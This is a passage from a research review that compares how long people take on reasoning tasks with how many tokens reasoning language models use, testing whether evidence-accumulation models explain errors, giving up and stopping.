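Davidson attributes the longer times to the need to consider more features, not to noisy evidence. If one post contains a much worse slur, that is enough to decide. If both contain the same slur, the person or model has to look at something else. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning support this account. In a sample of 200, they mentioned the posts' topic in 95% of cases where the slurs were the same and 78% where they differed, and mentioned likes and replies more often when the slurs were the same. The summaries may not describe how the model decided, but they show that the extra text was at least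 partly about extra features.

### What the match supports

Sequential sampling models predict that people will take longer and language models will use more tokens on the same problems, provided those problems give both of them weak evidence. Any account in which harder problems need more steps predicts this too. The difference between adding three numbers and adding two was among the most reliable in Hu and Wang's arithmetic data, for both people and language models, and the extra steps explain it without noise or a boundary. Davidson's results fit sequential sampling better, but checking one feature after another also explains them.

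A sharper comparison would hold the number of steps fixed and vary only the strength of the evidence. The letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues allows this, and models wrote only somewhat more when the margin between the two letters was narrow. If people doing the same task slowed down sharply at narrow margins and only slightly for longer sequences, their response times would depend on evidence strength, the central variable in sequential sampling, in a different way than the models' token counts do.

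The match is also about which questions take longer, and is not direct evidence of which answers are wrong. Arthur found that excluding wrong answers given by people or models did not significantly change the correlations for any model. A model could therefore match human times closely whether its errors were slow, fast or neither.

People and models tend to fail on the same questions. In Arthur's experiment, people were right 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 judged correctly and 47.8% of the time, about chance, on those it got wrong. Even combined with the match in effort, this doesn't show that the model's long traces were the wrong ones, because both correlations are moderate and each could come from a different set of stories.

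Davidson's experiment comes closest to showing that long reasoning can serve as a warning signal. Models chose the same post as the human participant on 51% to 63% of the pairs where they reasoned most, compared with 75% to 95% where they reasoned least. Chance agreement is 50%, so a model's choice was a poor guide to a person's when its reasoning was long. But the pairs had no right answer, so these disagreements were not errors, and only one person judged each pair. Testing whether people and models are also alike in their mistakes requires separating successful attempts from failed ones on the same question. Wang did this, and the results differed sharply between successful and failed attempts.

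## Successful and failed attempts by people and models

Hard questions can take both people and models longer than easy ones, but people may spend the extra time on attempts that succeed and models on attempts that fail. A person might drop a hard puzzle after two minutes and get it wrong, or work on it for ten minutes and solve it. A model might solve it with a short trace, or write a very long one and fail. Wang therefore distinguishes difficulty registration (whether harder questions take longer) from deliberation allocation (how a person or model distributes further work once a question proves hard). Average times for each question measure only the first, so Wang studied the second by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same question.

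Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data on six reasoning models for three tasks. H-ARC consists of coloured-grid puzzles, INTUIT tests intuitive reasoning, and Cortes tests relational reasoning with two possible answers. Wang left out arithmetic because none of the models made an error in it. The models are all open-weight and date from 2025, so the results may not apply to closed or newer models.

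### Comparing attempts at one question

Wang's simplest measure is Cohen's d, which here is the difference in average log duration between wrong and right attempts (wrong minus right), divided by the typical spread within the two groups. Duration means response time for people and trace length for models. A positive d means that wrong attempts are longer on average, but in a set of mixed difficulty this can happen even if duration and success are unrelated within every question.

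The main analysis removes the differences between questions with a regression:

log t = α + β·c + γ·(c × M) + agent + item + noise

Here t is the duration, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The item term, an item fixed effect, gives each question its own baseline. The agent term gives one baseline to people as a group and one to each model, so it does not matter that some models write more than others or that seconds and tokens are different units.

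The slope β then compares the lengths of people's right and wrong attempts at the same question, and β + γ does the same for models, so the interaction γ is the difference between the two slopes. Because the regression uses logarithms, a slope of 0.24 means that right attempts are exp(0.24), or about 1.27, times as long as wrong ones.

The table gives the results. Wang estimated the slopes for people and models separately and the interaction from both together.

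| Task | d, people | d, models | Slope, people | Slope, models | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

### Opposite slopes on visual puzzles

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected the human data for *H-ARC* by giving 1,729 people a few puzzles each, with no time limit. Each puzzle shows examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. People had three attempts at each puzzle, and Wang used the first.

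On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' successful traces were 24% shorter than their failed ones. A second method, which adjusts for each puzzle's average success rate instead of giving each puzzle its own baseline, gives a slope of −0.23 for the models. The range of d in the table covers the four models with at least 298 scored answers. Of the other two, one gave a readable final grid on only 119 of 400 puzzles, and the other had only four errors in the data.

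The models tended slightly to use more tokens on puzzles that took people longer to answer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between token counts and human response times.

Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the models' slope compares different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. A puzzle may be easy for DeepSeek-R1 and too hard for QwQ-32B, which would make the correct trace short and the wrong one long. Differences in drift rate between models are therefore enough to explain the slope. These data don't test the accumulator models' prediction for repeated attempts by a single model.

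The slope for people also comes from comparing different individuals, whom the released data do not identify, so it may partly reflect lasting differences between people who persist and people who do not.

### Why the overall difference for people is near zero

People's d of −0.10 on H-ARC is close to zero because it combines two opposite patterns. On any one puzzle, successful attempts took longer than failed ones. But people spent less time on easier puzzles, averaging about 42% less on a puzzle that everyone solved than on one that nobody solved. The many quick successes on easy puzzles lower the average time for successful attempts and hide the difference within each puzzle.

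The length gap between successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle also depended on difficulty. Successful attempts were 38% longer than failed ones on the hardest quarter of the puzzles and 14% longer on the easiest quarter, where the difference could be due to chance. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* (Krämer, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern in ability tests, where spending longer goes with more right answers on difficult items and fewer on easy ones.

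### Intuitive and relational reasoning

INTUIT showed the same pattern as H-ARC, though less clearly. People's slope of +0.10 could be due to chance, but the models' slope and the interaction were both reliably negative.

When Wang fitted people and models separately on Cortes, both slopes were positive. The models' wrong traces were still longer overall, so the models resembled people on H-ARC in one respect. Difficult questions lengthened their traces and caused errors, but models that got a given question right tended to write more than those that got it wrong.

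When Wang fitted people and models together, the models' slope on Cortes changed from +0.31 to −0.50. Both fits used the same 348 model answers to 58 questions, so the change must come from the baselines, which people and models share in the joint fit. People supplied 97% of the observations, so the baselines mostly reflect how much longer a hard question takes people. If hard questions lengthen models' traces by a larger factor, the baselines don't remove the full effect of difficulty from the models' data, and the remainder looks like an effect of failure.

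The interaction of −0.97 is therefore weak evidence that people and models allocate effort differently on Cortes, where each model also made only five to eight errors. This problem is less serious on H-ARC, where the separate slopes already have opposite signs.

### Giving up as a separate stopping rule

On H-ARC, people's wrong answers were faster than their right ones, a pattern that a simple accumulator cannot produce. Varying the drift would make wrong answers slower. Varying the starting point can make them faster, but only when the solver has given answers to favor at the start, and H-ARC solvers have to draw their own.

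One way to explain the pattern is to let an attempt end when the person gives up, as well as when they solve the problem. Ranger, Much and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models*, describe test-taking as a race between solving the problem and losing the will to continue. Each process advances at a constant speed, which varies between people and attempts, and the first to reach its threshold ends the attempt. If the person loses the will to continue first, they answer wrongly or guess. Some versions add a third process, in which a misunderstanding leads the person to a wrong answer.

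A simplified example shows how giving up affects the times. Suppose a person either solves a puzzle or gives up, and giving up always counts as an error. The median time to give up is 1 unit on every puzzle, while the median time needed to solve a puzzle is 0.5, 1 or 2 units, depending on its difficulty. Both times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for solving and 0.8 for giving up. The table gives geometric means, which correspond to Wang's averages of logarithms.

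| Puzzle | Solved | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Hard | 23% | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| All three together | 50% | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Successful attempts are longer on every puzzle, by 10% on the easy one and 85% on the hard one, but only 3% longer when the puzzles are combined. This pattern reproduces the main features of the human data on H-ARC, including the larger gap on harder puzzles. It appears only if the time people are willing to spend varies more than the time they need. If both had a standard deviation of 0.5, failed attempts would be longer on the easy puzzle and shorter on the hard one, as in the ability tests that Krämer and colleagues describe.

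People seem to differ greatly in persistence. Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024), in *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, gave 300 people Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of visual patterns. Differences in how much time people spent on the hard problems explained about 42% of the variation in overall performance.

Ranger and colleagues fitted their models to the answers of 543 people on a similar test. In the best-fitting model, people gave up more often on harder items. The median time before they gave up was short and hardly changed with difficulty. Completed attempts took longer on harder items, whether the answer was right or wrong.

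The fitted models also help to distinguish giving up from a lack of caution. Someone who accepts weaker evidence should still do better than chance, because partial progress improves a guess. But a model with random guessing after an interruption fitted better than one with guesses based on partial progress, and the estimated success rate of the guesses was only slightly above chance. Ranger and colleagues caution that the model can't establish that the second process is a loss of motivation. Fatigue or a deliberate test-taking strategy could produce the same result.

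Giving up can also be sensible when another step is unlikely to help, as the value-of-computation rule implies. Law, Stankov and Kleitman (2022), in *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering*, gave 176 people three tests in which they could decline to answer. People who often declined on one test tended to decline on the others and to have higher cognitive ability. Ranger and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between persistence and ability. Their participants had to choose an answer even after giving up, which may explain part of the difference.

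A collapsing boundary makes late answers less accurate than early ones. On hard puzzles, giving up instead makes early answers less accurate, because it can end an attempt before the person has made much progress.

### Grid actions and other causes of quick failures

Records of people's actions on H-ARC give this explanation some support. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter, so some failures followed much less work than others. When Wang added the number of edits to the regression, the slope for people fell by about half, from 0.24 to 0.13.

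But edits also take time. A person who has found the rule still has to draw the answer, and the time spent drawing is part of non-decision time in an accumulator model. LeGris and colleagues report that people spent an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the easier of their two puzzle sets. They used pauses of at least five seconds as a rough measure of thinking, and in attempts that led to a solution these pauses added up to only 1 minute 6 seconds. Success may therefore take longer partly because a correct grid takes longer to draw than a careless one.

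A better test would use only the time before the first edit. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) measured this time in 220 people working through 75 puzzles of the same kind. People took longer to make their first edit on harder puzzles, with a correlation of 0.69, but difficulty was unrelated to how many unnecessary edits they made. Comparing the times before the first edit for right and wrong attempts at each puzzle would show whether people who fail think for less time.

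Misleading evidence could cause some of the quick failures too. Ahn and colleagues found that many people submitted the same wrong grid on some puzzles. In one puzzle about counting and colouring, most of those who made a common error drew it with little exploration. They seem to have inferred a plausible but wrong rule instead of giving up. In an accumulator model, this corresponds to a negative drift rate.

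Other quick failures look more like giving up. LeGris and colleagues found that 9% to 10% of wrong submissions copied a grid that was already on the screen. People may also have used a quick first attempt to test an idea, since they learned whether it was right and could try twice more. On the easier set, the share of puzzles solved rose from 60% after one attempt to 73% after two. Wang's results are therefore consistent with people giving up, but they do not show how many of the quick failures happened for that reason.

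### Long failures in models

The models seem to stop in this second way less often. They did not produce the quick failures that made people's failed attempts shorter on H-ARC, and in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, they wrote to the token limit on nearly every question they failed. But token use fell on the largest puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues tested.

Wang also compared the wording of right and wrong traces, adjusting for length, question and model. On H-ARC, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 characters. If hedges reflect real uncertainty, the models detected that something was wrong but kept writing. Psychologists similarly distinguish monitoring (noticing that a problem is going badly) from control (acting on it).

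On Cortes, the difference in hedging could have been due to chance, but wrong traces were more repetitive. Their share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher, and their vocabulary was less varied. Wrong H-ARC traces did not show this extra repetition, so a warning based on the signs of failure in one task might miss failures in the other.

Continuing to reason may still have been worthwhile. Wang notes that de Varda and colleagues found that reasoning effort had a large effect on accuracy for these puzzles. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data can't be used to tell whether a model would have done as well with fewer tokens.

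Models that weren't trained to reason can also write more when they fail. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, produced longer outputs when it was wrong on Cortes (d = 1.41). It also did so on H-ARC (d = 0.52), but it solved only 18 puzzles there, too few to rule out chance.

### A strong length signal at low accuracy

The models solved few of the H-ARC puzzles, but trace length separated their right answers from their wrong ones very well. Wang does not stress this result, although it matters more for using trace length as a warning. The table combines counts from an earlier version of Wang's study with the values of d. The last three columns are estimates based on the same assumptions as the OpenThinker2 table. Under these assumptions, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

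| Model | Right answers | Accuracy | d | AUROC | Shorter half right | Longer half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 20 of 400 | 5% | 3.13 | 0.99 | 10% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32 of 388 | 8% | 2.27 | 0.95 | 16% | under 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67 of 389 | 17% | 1.47 | 0.85 | 31% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 of 298 | 20% | 1.81 | 0.90 | 38% | 3% |

These estimates are higher than the AUROCs on any of the ten question sets that Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2, although accuracy on those sets was at least 46%. The two least accurate models have the highest values, but QwQ-32B's value is based on only 20 right answers. Traces that ran out of tokens could inflate the estimates, but Wang's comparison uses only answers that could be scored, so it should exclude many of those traces.

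The pooled-drift formula for two answers fails badly here. It can produce accuracy this low only if the evidence is misleading, and misleading evidence puts the AUROC below 0.5. On an open-ended puzzle, a model can also fail by searching for a long time without finding the rule.

Low accuracy alone cannot explain why reasoning length showed no pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, because GLM-4.5-Air had a strong signal on H-ARC at 8% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in both experiments, scored 9% on the exam and 20% on H-ARC. The difference probably comes from the questions.

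How well trace length separates right answers from wrong ones seems to depend on whether the right answers come from a distinct group of easier questions. For example, a model could score 10% on each of two sets of 1,000 questions. In the first, it always solves 100 easy questions with short traces and always fails the other 900 with long ones, so length separates right from wrong perfectly. In the second, it has a 10% chance on every question, and trace length varies for unrelated reasons. The right answers are then a random sample of all the answers, and the AUROC is 0.5.

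H-ARC looks more like the first set. In Wang's second method, traces were about 70% shorter on a puzzle that every model solved than on one that none solved. Among models trying the same puzzle, correct traces were only about 21% shorter than wrong ones. Most of the signal in trace length therefore comes from differences between puzzles, as a wide spread of difficulty would produce.

There is good evidence of such a spread for people. In the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, between 12% and 98% of people solved a puzzle on the first attempt, depending on the puzzle. For language models, difficulty may also vary with grid size, because a model that works in text has to write out a large grid cell by cell, which lengthens the trace and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. For people, grid size had little or no relation to difficulty in either study of the puzzles. If size matters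 much more for models, the number of cells might predict their errors nearly as well as trace length does.

Humanity's Last Exam may be closer to the second set, because its organisers removed the questions that leading models could answer. A wide spread of difficulty is not enough to link time and error if the easy questions are missing. In the earlier worked example, such a filter removed the link but left most of the spread. The exam's mixture of subjects may also contribute.

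A researcher could test this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 ten times on every question in both sets and counting how often it solves each one. The explanation predicts that most right answers on H-ARC come from puzzles the model solves nearly every time, while those on the exam come from many questions it solves only once or twice. If the exam's right answers also came mostly from questions the model nearly always solves, a lack of easy questions could not explain the flat line. The same runs would show whether the model's longer traces on the same question are more often wrong, which Wang's data cannot show.

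## Whether a reasoning trace behaves like accumulating evidence

An accumulator model can match how long traces are and how often they end in errors without describing what happens inside them. The lengths alone reveal little about that process. For example, *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, for three language models, the token counts of many responses to a single problem closely followed a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. A gamma distribution describes the time needed to finish a fixed number of steps in a row when each step takes a random time. A running total that drifts toward a single boundary instead produces an inverse Gaussian distribution.

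The gamma and inverse Gaussian distributions can be hard to tell apart. If both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the slowest 5% of responses start at 1.94 under the gamma and 1.96 under the inverse Gaussian. A good fit to either therefore can't show whether a model was weighing evidence or working through a list of steps. Neither distribution fitted Qwen3-4B-Instruct's token counts, because they had two peaks. The model may have recalled a memorised solution on some attempts and worked one out on others.

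### Repeated attempts at one problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem gives a sharper test. With one drift rate, an unbiased start and fixed boundaries, right and wrong attempts should be equally long. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) gave two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems, and kept the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 in the 7-billion-parameter model. People showed the opposite pattern on H-ARC, where successful attempts at a puzzle took longer than failed ones.

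The pattern was more complicated in DeepSeek-R1 itself, whose accuracy on several problems rose with reasoning length, peaked and then fell. Marjanović and colleagues had it attempt each of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 50 times and grouped the attempts by length. The curve for a single problem is rough, since five equal groups would have only ten attempts each, with a typical sampling error of 16 percentage points at 50% accuracy. But the average over all 30 problems had the same shape.

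To produce this shape, an accumulator model needs variation in its starting point, which makes the fastest answers less accurate, and in its drift, which makes the slowest less accurate. Suppose the boundary, the noise, the mean drift and the standard deviation of the drift are all 1, and attempts start at +0.5 or −0.5 equally often. Accuracy is then 71% for attempts that end at t = 0.1, 78% at t = 0.5 and 67% at t = 2. The simpler explanation suggested for multiplication, that short attempts skip steps and long ones contain mistakes, would also fit.

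Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, found a similar peak in accuracy for each combination of model and task, using 15 models and ten tasks. They mostly took one response per question, so their curves compare different questions. But they also varied the number of steps a question required independently of the number of states the solver had to tell apart. For example, working out whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones involves only two states, however long the string is. The length at which accuracy peaked had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states, which suggests that it depends mostly on how much work a procedure takes.

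Wrong answers can also come early. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its internal state through the same layers several times. On a logic task, responses that settled on an answer early tended to be wrong, and this timing separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.78. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC was only 0.53. These comparisons were exploratory, made after the main result was known.

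Accumulator models can fit any of these patterns, so results from repeated attempts at the same problem only weakly support the theory unless a researcher separately measures what varies between attempts.

### Long wrong answers created by a token limit

Token limits may explain part of the difference in length between right and wrong answers, because they produce long wrong answers even if length and accuracy are otherwise unrelated.

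Suppose a model would get a problem right on 70% of attempts, whatever their length. The lengths are lognormally distributed, with a median of 8,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.6 in log length. A limit of 16,000 tokens then cuts off 12% of attempts, which count as wrong and make up 32% of all wrong answers. Wrong answers become about 2,600 tokens longer than right ones on average, and the AUROC of length as a predictor of error rises from 0.5 to 0.66. With a median of 12,000 tokens and the same limit, the gap grows to about 3,900 tokens.

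Yi and colleagues limited responses to 16,000 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME problems averaged 11,382 tokens. Many attempts probably reached the limit, so it could account for a substantial part of the gap of more than 5,000 tokens. A higher limit would not have made all of them correct, since in one example from the smaller model the text had broken down into fragments and repetitions of "Wait". For DeepSeek-R1, the 32,000-token limit may have contributed to the fall in accuracy among the longest attempts, but it cannot explain the rise before the peak.

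Excluding unfinished responses, as *U-Space* did, removes these artificial errors but also attempts that might eventually have succeeded. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) instead made two reasoning models stop reasoning if they had not answered within 2,048 tokens, then gave them up to 512 more to answer. About 10% of responses still had no answer. Forcing an answer resembles giving people a deadline, and it keeps more of the difficult attempts in the data. But the researcher decides when those attempts end, so we can learn little from their length about the model's own stopping rule.

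### How early the outcome becomes predictable

If evidence builds up during a trace, the outcome of an attempt should become predictable gradually. In the drift-diffusion model with v, a and s equal to 1, every attempt starts with an 88% chance of success. At that point, someone who knew the drift rate could predict how often attempts would succeed, but not which ones. The chance rises to 97% if the running total reaches +0.5 and falls to 64% if it reaches −0.5.

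David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activations of two models as they solved 1,500 mathematics problems, half from the easiest two levels of a benchmark and half from the hardest two. After four tokens of reasoning, the probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an average AUROC of 0.84. Predictions based on the length so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59.

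But each model answered each problem only once, so the probes could succeed by recognising hard problems. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy group and 32.1% of the hard group, so predicting correctness from the group alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probes scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, but problems in the same group still differ in difficulty.

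David also limited responses to 512 tokens. In Althoubi's experiment, the same model averaged about 5,250 tokens and got 96% right on problems from the same benchmark. The probes may therefore have partly predicted whether the model could finish within 512 tokens.

A comparison of attempts at the same question gave a much weaker result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe on 253 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same GSM8K problem. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs, with an uncertainty interval of 45% to 61%, so there could still be a modest signal. But the difference between this 53% and the 0.84 in David's experiment would be expected if early probes mainly detect difficulty, which corresponds to drift rate in an accumulator model.

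### Uncertainty over the course of a trace

Grünefeld and colleagues measured how uncertainty changes over a whole trace. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles. For each trace, they recorded average uncertainty near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely uncertainty followed a straight line. They used three measures of uncertainty, applied to both the next token and the eventual answer.

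These features predicted whether GSM8K answers were right with AUROCs of up to 0.807 when computed from the whole trace and up to 0.801 from only the first 300 tokens. Prediction improved steadily as more of the trace became available, which fits with evidence accumulating. But 300 tokens may be most of a solution to a simple problem, and these comparisons were also between answers to different questions.

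Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less over the course of the trace. The paper's discussion reverses the comparison of slopes, but its detailed results support the version given here. An accumulator with weak drift would also gain certainty slowly. But the next token becomes easier to predict as a solution takes shape, so uncertainty could fall without any weighing of evidence.

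One measure went in the opposite direction and was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. It estimates how much an answer's probability would change if the model had learned slightly different parameters. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers were closer to what the models had seen in training. That would fit misleading evidence, or negative drift, but this interpretation depends on an approximate measure.

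They also describe an error that arose at one identifiable point. The model was asked how much more likely one event was than another, given probabilities of 50% and 25%. The expected answer was the difference, 25%, but in one trace the model chose the ratio and answered 200%. Uncertainty at that choice was about 2.4 times the average for the surrounding text. The error looks more like the result of one wrong choice at a forking token than of many small pieces of evidence adding up.

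### Text written after the last change of answer

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* interrupted reasoning traces at intervals and made the models answer. In many traces the answer never changed, and in the others it changed only a few times.

Reasoning after the last change does not by itself contradict an accumulator model. Once the running total crosses zero for the last time, it still has to reach a boundary. The average time this takes is

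time after the last change of lead = [a/tanh(va/s²) − s²/v] / v

With v, a and s equal to 1, this is 0.31 out of an average decision time of 0.76, or 41%. The model's confidence in its answer could therefore still be rising during the tokens after the last change. Those tokens count as non-decision time only if its confidence has stopped rising.

Shortening a reasoning trace can help show whether it behaves like accumulating evidence. Marjanović and colleagues limited DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GSM8K and made it answer from an unfinished trace. Unlimited traces averaged 1,388 tokens, and cutting them by nearly half had little effect on accuracy.

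In the drift-diffusion model, lowering the boundary enough to halve the average time would reduce accuracy from 88% to 79% if the boundary started at 1, but only from almost 100% to 98% if it started at 4. The result fits either a very demanding stopping rule on easy problems or a lot of redundant text.

### Lengthening a trace without adding evidence

The October 2026 study *U-Space* tested length more directly by varying only the amount of irrelevant text in the reasoning trace. The researchers first asked Gemma 4 to answer 24 simple factual questions, such as the colour of snow, with no reasoning. They then filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) for up to 20,000 tokens and checked that the model would still give the same answer.

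| Uncertainty score | How the score works | Effect of more counting |
|---|---|---|
| Summed surprise | Adds up how improbable each token was | Rose |
| TokUR | Adds up how much token probabilities change when the model's weights are slightly disturbed | Rose |
| Average surprise, entropy and two similar scores | Average a measure over all tokens | Moved toward the value for counting |
| First-token probability | Uses only the first token | Hardly changed |
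| U-Space alignment | Compares the internal state at the end of reasoning with directions linked to words of doubt | Changed modestly, then levelled off |

The summed scores rose because every extra token added to the total. The averages moved because predictable counting diluted them. The alignment score is the most relevant because it measures the model's state at one point. If the model treated a long trace as a sign that the question was hard, this score should have kept rising, but it didn't.

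Length alone therefore does not seem to make the model more doubtful, at least on easy questions. That fits an accumulator, whose running total stays the same on average when no evidence arrives, but it also fits most other explanations. The experiment couldn't test whether longer reasoning causes errors, because the researchers kept the answer fixed. They also supplied the counting themselves, and a model might respond differently to thousands of tokens of its own failed attempts.

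The researchers also added a direction linked to ambiguity to Qwen3.5's internal state for 50 tokens of its reasoning, and in their example the model lost confidence in that part of the trace. Measuring the length of the rest of the trace would test the boundary. If a model stops when it is certain enough, lowering its certainty partway through should make it reason for longer.

### Certainty at the moment of stopping

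With a constant boundary, every decision ends with the same amount of evidence. So among decisions that took equally long, the strength of the final evidence should not differ between right and wrong answers.

*U-Space* provides data for a rough version of this test. It sorted responses into ten groups by length and measured how well each score separated right from wrong answers within the groups. The AUROC of length fell to about 0.52, as expected when lengths are similar. But the alignment score at the end of reasoning still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.68 in the three models, so among responses of similar length, internal uncertainty at the end was generally higher before wrong answers than before right ones.

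This is evidence against a single fixed boundary on certainty, because the models seem to stop at different levels of certainty. It isn't conclusive, because some questions need more routine writing than others, so two traces of equal length may contain different amounts of deciding. The alignment score may also reflect signs of difficulty that an accumulator's running total would not include.

### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

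On most questions, researchers can't say what the pieces of evidence are. The letter-counting task makes them explicit, since each target letter adds one to the count for one answer or the other. In their September 2026 study, Xue and colleagues measured how much each letter influenced the final choice by fitting

preference for A over B = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

where A and B are the two target letters. Each x is 1 if the letter in that position is A, −1 if it is B and 0 for any other letter, and each w is the influence of that position. Perfect counting gives every position the same weight. Forgetting gives later letters more weight, while stopping as soon as one letter is far enough ahead gives earlier letters more weight.

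Without reasoning, the seven models did about as well as guessing in most conditions. The first letter had a little influence on their answers, the middle letters had hardly any, and the last few had the most. When the models reasoned before answering, all the letters had nearly equal influence. The models still paid little direct attention to the middle letters when producing the final answer. In the traces the researchers examined, the models had written out intermediate counts and used those to answer.

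This is good evidence that reasoning lets a model combine all the information it has, but the process looks more like counting through a list than stopping once the evidence reaches a boundary. In the standard condition, the sequence had 40 letters and one target led by about four. A model could have stopped its recount once one letter was well ahead, which would have given the early letters more weight. The nearly equal weights suggest that it usually counted to the end, as does the earlier finding that trace length depended more on the number of letters than on the margin.

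Xue and colleagues warn that the weights describe how the letters relate to the answer and are not an estimate of an internal accumulator. They also cannot rule out that the models had a count before they began reasoning and used the trace only to retrieve it.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted a model of evidence accumulation to the choices of people and language models. In the task, one of four buttons was biased to show red 90% of the time, and the others showed red half the time. After 2 to 15 tries, the player named the biased button.

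In the fitted model, evidence from earlier rounds can fade. If the fading rate is β, evidence from k rounds ago has a weight of exp(−βk). With β at 0.2, evidence from ten rounds ago has 14% of its original weight, and with β at zero, all evidence counts equally. A negative β gives the earliest evidence the most weight. More reasoning generally moved β closer to zero and made final choices follow the evidence more closely. Across eight models tested at low and high reasoning effort, high effort reduced losses from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from poorly choosing which button to try by only 3.0 points.

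Token counts did not rise with these gains. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on final decisions, although reasoning helped the final decisions more. A longer trace can therefore come with a smaller improvement in how a model uses evidence.

### Systems that accumulate evidence by design

Some AI systems are built with a running total and a boundary. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for questions with two possible answers. The method queries language models one at a time, updates the probability of each answer after every response, and stops when the estimated chance of error falls below a chosen limit. This is a version of Wald's test, and the number of queries is a true first-passage time, the time at which a running total first reaches a boundary.

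If a system with one model assumes the model is right 70% of the time, the system has to continue until one answer leads by four to get the estimated error below 5%. The table shows what happens when the model's real accuracy varies from question to question.

| Chance that one response is right | Average number of responses | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 9.3 | 97% |
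| 55% | 15.2 | 69% |
| 30% | 9.3 | 3% |

This system behaves as the theory predicts. On any one question, right and wrong decisions take the same number of responses on average. Across the first three kinds of question, decisions that take more responses are more likely to be wrong. The last row shows a misleading question, on which the system reaches the wrong answer as quickly as it reaches the right answer to a question the model gets right 70% of the time.

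The last two rows also show that the system estimates its error at about 3% every time it stops, even though its real error rate on misleading questions is 97%. The calculation assumes that each new response provides independent evidence, but a model that misunderstands a question may repeat its mistake. Using models with different weaknesses may help. Li and colleagues prove that when the required error rate is very low, switching between two well-chosen models costs almost as little as the best possible policy.

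Stopping rules can also work inside a single trace. David describes HALT-CoT, a method that repeatedly measures a model's uncertainty about its answer and ends the reasoning when the uncertainty falls below a threshold. On GSM8K, it cut token use by 15% to 30% and changed accuracy by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

A developer could also count uncertainty words and send a question to a person at, say, the tenth "wait" or "maybe". If these words appeared at a constant rate, the lengths of the stopped traces would follow a gamma distribution, which also fits ordinary token counts. In both systems we know the boundary because someone chose it, but an ordinary trace can have the same distribution of lengths without one.

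### Fitting the full model to token counts

The clearest support for the idea that models accumulate evidence as they reason comes from the letter and button tasks, where reasoning helps them weigh separate pieces of evidence more evenly. There is no comparable support for a fixed boundary, and the doubt that remains when models stop reasoning is evidence against one. Variation in drift is supported only as a description of the results, because other processes can also make hard questions slow and error-prone.

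None of these studies fits a full accumulator model to token counts, which would mean estimating a drift rate, a boundary and a non-decision length from right and wrong answers together. Guiomar and colleagues come closest, but they fitted their model to choices instead of token counts, and it has no stopping boundary because they fixed the number of rounds in advance. The Latency-Response Theory model uses accuracy and trace length together, but it is meant for evaluating language models. Someone may have published a full fit elsewhere, and the data for one would be easy to collect.

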